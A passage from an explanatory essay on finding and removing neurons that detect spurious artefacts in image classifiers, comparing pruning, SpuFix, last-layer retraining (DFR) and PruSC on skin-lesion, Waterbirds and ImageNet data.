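All four searches could miss artefacts that have no specific location in the image, such as the changed brightness of the X-rays in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. The searches also concentrate on the last layers before the classification. If many late neurons each respond slightly to an artefact, it might be easier to find earlier in the network, where fewer neurons may respond to it.

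Image generators help mainly after a search has raised a suspicion, as when Augustin and colleagues used *DiG-IN* to test the fiddler crab neuron. MAIA, a system from 2024, automates more of the work by using a vision-language model to collect a neuron's top images, generate or edit images to test a guess, and write a description. This could replace many hours of looking at patches, but a person still has to decide whether what the neuron responds to is part of the object.

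### Medical images

In medicine, that decision can sometimes be based on an existing clinical standard. For a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, Dreyer and colleagues used the ABCDE rule, a checklist of features such as asymmetry and an irregular border. A neuron that responds to none of these features but still affects the diagnosis is worth examining more closely.

Medical networks can also inherit artefact detectors from ImageNet, because developers often start with a network trained on photographs. Bykov and colleagues retrained all the weights of DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays and tested its Latin-text neuron again. Its AUC for detecting text fell only from 0.84 to 0.81, and the neuron was still an outlier. They didn't test whether the diagnoses depended on this neuron, but that is a real risk because X-rays often carry printed markers. Singla and colleagues cite a 2021 study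 in which a network for detecting COVID-19 had learned to use these markers.

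## Does removing artefact-detecting neurons end the reliance?

Removing the neurons that detect an artefact usually reduces a network's reliance on it but rarely ends it. The artefact can still affect the output through neurons that nobody labelled as artefact detectors, including some that the network also needs to recognise the object. The repairs that have worked best retrain part or all of the network, or search all its layers for connections to cut.

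### Repairing a melanoma classifier

Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs on a VGG-16 that classifies skin conditions as melanoma or "other". Its penultimate layer has 512 neurons, some of which detected rulers, blue plasters or red skin. The network treated red skin and plasters as strong evidence for "other", and used rulers slightly more as evidence for melanoma than for "other".

For one repair, the researchers deleted 40 neurons associated with artefacts and left the rest of the network unchanged. For the other, they retrained the network. They used the images that most activated the artefact neurons to find and remove training photographs that contained artefacts, and they pasted hand-made artefacts onto randomly chosen images during training.

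Both repairs raised accuracy on clean test images. Accuracy rose most for melanoma, from 71.4% to 72.8%, though Dreyer and colleagues don't specify which repair produced the 72.8%.

They then added artefacts to the clean images. They cut rulers and plasters out of real photographs, and imitated red skin by mixing every pixel with a fixed pink:

new colour = 0.7 × old colour + 0.3 × (231, 128, 151)

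The pruned network was only slightly less sensitive to artefacts than the original. Adding red still lowered its accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20 percentage points. Retraining greatly reduced the sensitivity to all three artefacts.

It is odd that red caused errors on these images, because the network had treated red skin as a sign of "other". Reddening a non-melanoma image should therefore have made the right answer more likely. The tint probably affected the output through something besides the red-skin neurons, possibly the lesion itself. The formula turns a brown pixel of (120, 80, 60) into (153, 94, 87) and reduces every contrast between lesion and skin by 30%. Colour is a legitimate sign of melanoma, so the test may partly measure the effect of changing the lesion's appearance, which deleting artefact neurons wouldn't fix.

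The test also favours retraining, because the retrained network had already seen hand-made versions of such artefacts. It doesn't show how that network would handle a kind of artefact that nobody had pasted into its training images.

### Copies in other neurons

Deletion may have achieved so little because other neurons detected the same artefacts, as with the three water neurons in the boat example, but Dreyer and colleagues didn't test why. Suppose ten neurons respond to a coloured patch on the skin, and each adds 0.5 to the lead of "benign" over "malignant". In a photograph of a malignant lesion with a patch, the lesion reduces the lead by 2, so "benign" is ahead by 10 × 0.5 − 2 = 3.

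| Patch neurons deleted | Lead of "benign" | Probability of "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 6 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 10 | −2.0 | 12% |

Testing the neurons one at a time would underestimate their combined effect. Deleting each neuron alone lowers the probability by about 3 points, and these drops add up to 28 points, but deleting all ten together lowers it by 83. Softmax probabilities change little when one class is far ahead, so the first few deletions seem to have hardly any effect.

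Measuring logits avoids this in the penultimate layer, because the neurons' contributions to them add up. In earlier layers, a copy can go undetected even in the logits. Suppose two neurons have outputs a₁ and a₂, both equal to 2 when a patch is present, and a later neuron outputs max(0, 2 − a₁ − a₂). Either neuron is enough to keep the later one at 0, so deleting only one changes nothing. Deleting both raises the later neuron's output to 2.

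An engineer can delete only the artefact-detecting neurons they find, and top patches may not reveal those that respond more strongly to something else. The 40 deleted neurons were only 8% of their layer. Nanda and colleagues found that information about object classes can be spread so widely across a layer that a random tenth of its neurons is nearly enough for some tasks. If information about artefacts is spread in the same way, most of it would remain after 40 neurons were deleted.

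### Deleting the clearest detectors

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, examined this problem with skin photographs from ISIC, the archive that Dreyer and colleagues' data came from. In their training set, 47% of the benign photographs show a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones do. For the test, they inserted patches into malignant photographs.

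They gave each neuron in a ResNet-18's penultimate layer a spurious score,

s = (1/N) Σ (highlighted pixels on the patch) / (all highlighted pixels)

where the sum runs over N = 50 training images and a heatmap supplies the highlighted pixels. If a neuron's heatmap highlights 200 pixels and 150 of them lie on the patch, that image counts as 0.75. The scores ranged from 0 to 0.8.

They then zeroed the outgoing weights of every neuron that scored above 0.7. In a separate comparison, they retrained the last layer on a set with equal numbers from each group. The table gives accuracies in percent, and its last column is the accuracy on malignant images without a patch minus the accuracy on those with one.

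| Repair | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch | Cost of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 99 | 57 | 37 | 20 |
| Detectors deleted | 90 | 100 | 59 | 40 | 19 |
| Last layer retrained | 81 | 99 | 75 | 51 | 24 |
| Both | 81 | 99 | 77 | 56 | 21 |

Deleting the neurons raised accuracy in the worst group by 3 points, and Le and colleagues conclude that turning them off improves robustness. I think the last column weakens that conclusion. A patch lowered the original network's accuracy on malignant images by 20 points, and after each repair it still lowered accuracy by between 19 and 24 points. The repaired networks were more likely to diagnose malignancy in general, which helped the worst group without much reducing their reliance on the patch.

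A gain in worst-group accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the network relies less on the artefact. A better test is to run the network on the same images with and without the artefact and compare the results.

### Neurons with more than one role

Many neurons had middling scores and responded to the patch in some images and to the lesion in others. The patch can still influence the prediction through such a neuron, but deleting the neuron also loses information about the lesion.

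Deleting a pure artefact detector can even increase reliance. Suppose that neuron A outputs l + p, where l is the evidence of malignancy in the lesion and p is the strength of a patch, and neuron B outputs only p. If the malignant logit is A − B, the patch cancels out:

(l + p) − p = l

With l = 2 and p = 3, the logit is 2 with or without a patch. B's top image patches would all show coloured patches, so someone might well delete it. The logit then becomes A = 5, and the network treats a patch as evidence of malignancy. Checking the sign of each neuron's outgoing weight before deleting it doesn't fully solve this, because a negative weight could either cancel another neuron's response or be a harmful reliance itself. Running patched images before and after the deletion would show which it was.

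### Earlier layers and vision transformers

Le and colleagues also looked for the patch throughout the ResNet-18. They froze its weights and learned which connections to keep, using training data without one of the three groups. They aimed to remove the connections that served only the missing group.

When they left out benign images with patches, the patch lost most of its influence. Accuracy on malignant images was 49% without a patch and 45% with one, a difference of 4 points instead of 20. However, accuracy without a patch had fallen from 57% to 49%, so some of the deleted connections had evidently helped the network recognise malignant lesions.

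Leaving out benign images without patches had a larger effect. Accuracy on that group fell from 92% to 18%, but accuracy on benign images with patches stayed at 99%. The patch was enough for a benign diagnosis even after the network had lost most of its ability to recognise benign lesions without it.

These experiments changed connections throughout the network and reduced the patch's effect far more than deleting the clearest detectors in the penultimate layer did. By that layer, the network may already have mixed the patch with other features in many neurons.

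Artefact detectors to delete were harder to find in vision transformers. The average spurious score on the skin images was 0.23 in a ViT-B/16, compared with 0.40 in the ResNet-18, and few neurons focused clearly on the patch. Transformers combine information from different parts of an image through attention heads, which calculate how much each part should draw on every other part. In one layer, several heads linked a piece of the lesion strongly to the coloured patch. This is only one example, but it shows how information about the lesion and the patch can mix before the penultimate layer.

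### Deleting text detectors

Removing neurons has helped in a network where many of them detected one obvious artefact. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes and wrote the correct class name in a corner of half the training images. Each test image had a random class name, which was usually wrong. The network classified 58.8% of these images correctly, compared with 69.9% of images without misleading text.

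Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN, a system that describes each neuron based on the image regions that activate it most. MILAN described 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined as responding to text, words or letters. The researchers ablated each of these 300 neurons separately to measure how much validation accuracy fell, then deleted them in order, starting with the least important.

Deleting 13 neurons raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, closing 44% of the gap. Applying the same procedure to all neurons, whatever their descriptions, gained less than one point, so the descriptions helped find the right neurons. But the choice of 13 depended on results on misleading images. When the choice was made without such images, the gain was 3.1 points.

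The order of deletion may have limited the gain. The validation images came from the training data, so about half of them presumably carried the correct class name. Deleting a text neuron that the network relied on heavily would lower accuracy on those images, so the procedure would rank that neuron as important and delete it late. Ranking the neurons on images without text would avoid this problem.

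Changing the training data doesn't necessarily prevent a network from developing unwanted detectors either. Hernandez and colleagues compared networks trained on ordinary ImageNet with networks trained on a version with blurred faces. Using MILAN, they found 213 face neurons in the ordinary networks and 142 in the networks trained on blurred faces, some of which seemed to prefer female or Asian faces. The presence of these neurons doesn't show that the networks relied on them.

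### Clipping a contribution instead of deleting neurons

Neuhaus and colleagues developed a more selective repair called SpuFix. It uses the neural PCA components that they had labelled spurious, and subtracts a component's contribution to the class's logit when that contribution is positive:

f_fixed(x) = f(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0)

where f is the original logit of the class, α_l is the contribution of component l, and the sum runs over the class's spurious components. If the bird-feeder component adds 4 to the hummingbird logit, SpuFix takes the 4 away. If it lowers the logit by 1, SpuFix does nothing, because a negative contribution can mean something different.

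SpuFix doesn't affect the logits of other classes. For example, a neuron that responds to feeders can still contribute to the class "bee", whereas deleting the neuron would remove its contribution to all 1,000 classes.

To repair a different network, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the combination of its neurons whose contribution to the class varies most closely with α_l over the training images, then clip that combination. This needs no new labels or retraining.

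They tested the repaired networks on Spurious ImageNet. The last column shows the fraction of the gap to a perfect score of 1 that the repair closed.

| Network | Extra training data | AUC before | AUC after | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | None | 0.630 | 0.763 | 36% |
| VOLO-D5 | None | 0.882 | 0.907 | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-L | None | 0.803 | 0.819 | 8% |
| ViT-B | None | 0.850 | 0.859 | 6% |
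| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 0.917 | 0.925 | 10% |
| ViT-L, from CLIP | LAION-2B | 0.912 | 0.914 | 2% |

ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.6 points in the robust ResNet-50 and by no more than 0.1 in the others. Neuhaus and colleagues regard some of the robust network's extra errors as a good sign, because in classes such as "puck" the cropped test image often doesn't show the object, so the network could only have been right by relying on the context.

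The test was easy for the robust ResNet-50 because Neuhaus and colleagues collected the photographs by searching for high values of α_l in that network, and SpuFix subtracts α_l. Even so, the AUC rose only to 0.763, so the features must still have raised the class's score in other ways. For hummingbirds, clipping only the second component would leave the third, which also responds to parts of feeders.

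The gains were much smaller in most of the other networks. These networks may represent the same feature across several combinations of neurons, in which case clipping the best match would remove only part of the feature's influence. SpuFix still seems worth using because it reduces accuracy so little, but applying it does not prove that a network no longer relies on bird feeders.

### Do a few neurons memorise the exceptions?

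In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that a very small set of neurons plays a key role in poor performance on the exceptions to a correlation. Their claim seems to conflict with the evidence that spurious features are spread across a network. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of the birds are on the expected background, and the exceptions form two minority groups.

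In a ResNet-50, zeroing up to three of the neurons with the largest loss gradient for each group changed training accuracy by up to 11.96 points in the minority groups but by no more than 2.15 points in the majority groups. Choosing the neurons with the largest weights instead gave similar results.

The difference is less striking in numbers of images. Le and colleagues count 185 landbirds on water and 55 waterbirds on land in the training set, so 11.96 points is at most about 22 images. In the majority groups, 2.15 points is at least 22 images. The network also classified 97% of majority images correctly, but only 48% and 70% of images in the two minority groups. More minority images may therefore have been close to the decision boundary, where a small disturbance can change the prediction.

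There is some evidence of memorisation, though. You et al. report that modifying these neurons lowered training accuracy in the minority groups while test accuracy stayed fairly stable. In what appears to be the largest change, training accuracy for landbirds on water fell from 47.83% to 35.87%, almost exactly their test accuracy of 35.68%.

This result is compatible with widespread background detectors, because a neuron that memorises exceptions needn't detect the background. Such a neuron may help the network classify a particular landbird correctly despite the water behind it. Deleting it would remove that correction, but the network would still use water to classify birds.

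*FairDropout* (2025) reports a related result for CelebA, a celebrity photo dataset in which blond men are the minority group. Changing the prediction for a minority example required deleting fewer neurons than for other examples. But deleting the neurons most critical to minority examples had less effect on training accuracy in the worst-performing group than deleting those most critical to other examples. This suggests that the neurons important for classifying one photo of a blond man often matter little for classifying the others.

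Both studies propose changing how the network is trained instead of searching for neurons to delete afterwards. You et al. train the network by contrasting it with a pruned copy of itself, and *FairDropout* directs the memorisation of examples to specific neurons.

### Retraining the last layer

An engineer can also keep all the neurons and change how the classifier uses them. Deep feature re-weighting (DFR), developed by Kirichenko and colleagues, freezes every layer except the last and retrains that layer on a set with equal numbers of images from each group. If landbirds appear on water as often as on land, the background no longer helps predict the bird, so the new weights should give it little overall influence.

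Le and colleagues tested DFR on two networks. The table gives accuracy in the worst group and the average spurious score of the neurons in use:

| Network and images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Last-layer weights set to zero | Spurious score before | Spurious score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, skin | 37% | 71% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46% | 82% | 52% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
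| ViT-B/16, skin | 16% | 76% | 89% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 66% | 86% | 37% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

These gains are much larger than the 3 points from deleting the clearest patch detectors. The ResNet-18's overall accuracy rose from 83% to 87% on Waterbirds but fell from 85% to 79% on the skin images.

The average spurious score hardly changed, and Le and colleagues conclude that DFR recombines the neurons rather than removing the spurious features. That seems to describe correctly what the network still represents. But the score doesn't show that the output still depends on the patch, because the average ignores the size and sign of the new weights. In the example with neurons A and B, both neurons respond to patches, but the logit A − B doesn't depend on the patches.

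DFR needs labels for both the artefact and the class, and enough images of every combination of the two. The skin training set has no malignant images with patches, so someone would have to find or make them. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) reports that the SELF method avoids the extra labels by retraining the last layer on images for which the finished network and an earlier version of it disagree. This assumes that those images include enough exceptions to the link between artefact and class.

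### Learning which connections to remove

Their own method, PruSC, uses no artefact labels and prunes connections throughout the network. It relies on the observation that images with the same artefact often have similar feature vectors. The procedure has three steps:

1. Group the training images by their vectors in the penultimate layer.
2. Freeze the network's weights and give each connection an adjustable value that determines whether to keep it.
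3. Adjust these values to break up the groups while keeping images of each class together, with a penalty that removes connections the task doesn't need.

On the skin images, PruSC raised the ResNet-18's accuracy in the worst group from 37% to 73%, about as much as DFR did. It also reduced the average spurious score from 0.40 to 0.18, so the remaining neurons focused less on patches. It did this by removing 65% of the weights in the last layer and 48% of those in the whole network, a much larger intervention than deleting 40 neurons from the melanoma classifier.

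The groups needn't correspond to artefacts, however. Le and colleagues found that the groups in CelebA matched attributes such as age and the presence of a beard. In a medical dataset, a group might contain a rare form of the disease, and breaking it up could remove connections that the network needs to recognise that form.

PruSC and DFR can only use features that the network has already learned. Le and colleagues tested how much a ResNet-18 learns about birds when it trains only on Waterbirds images that show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. It correctly classified 34% of landbirds on water and 22% of waterbirds on land, compared with 98% and 84% when it had trained on equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. The network had learned something about the birds themselves, since it would otherwise have got almost all of these images wrong. If a network has learned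 too little about the object, the engineer has to retrain more than the last layer, with images in which the object and the artefact appear separately.
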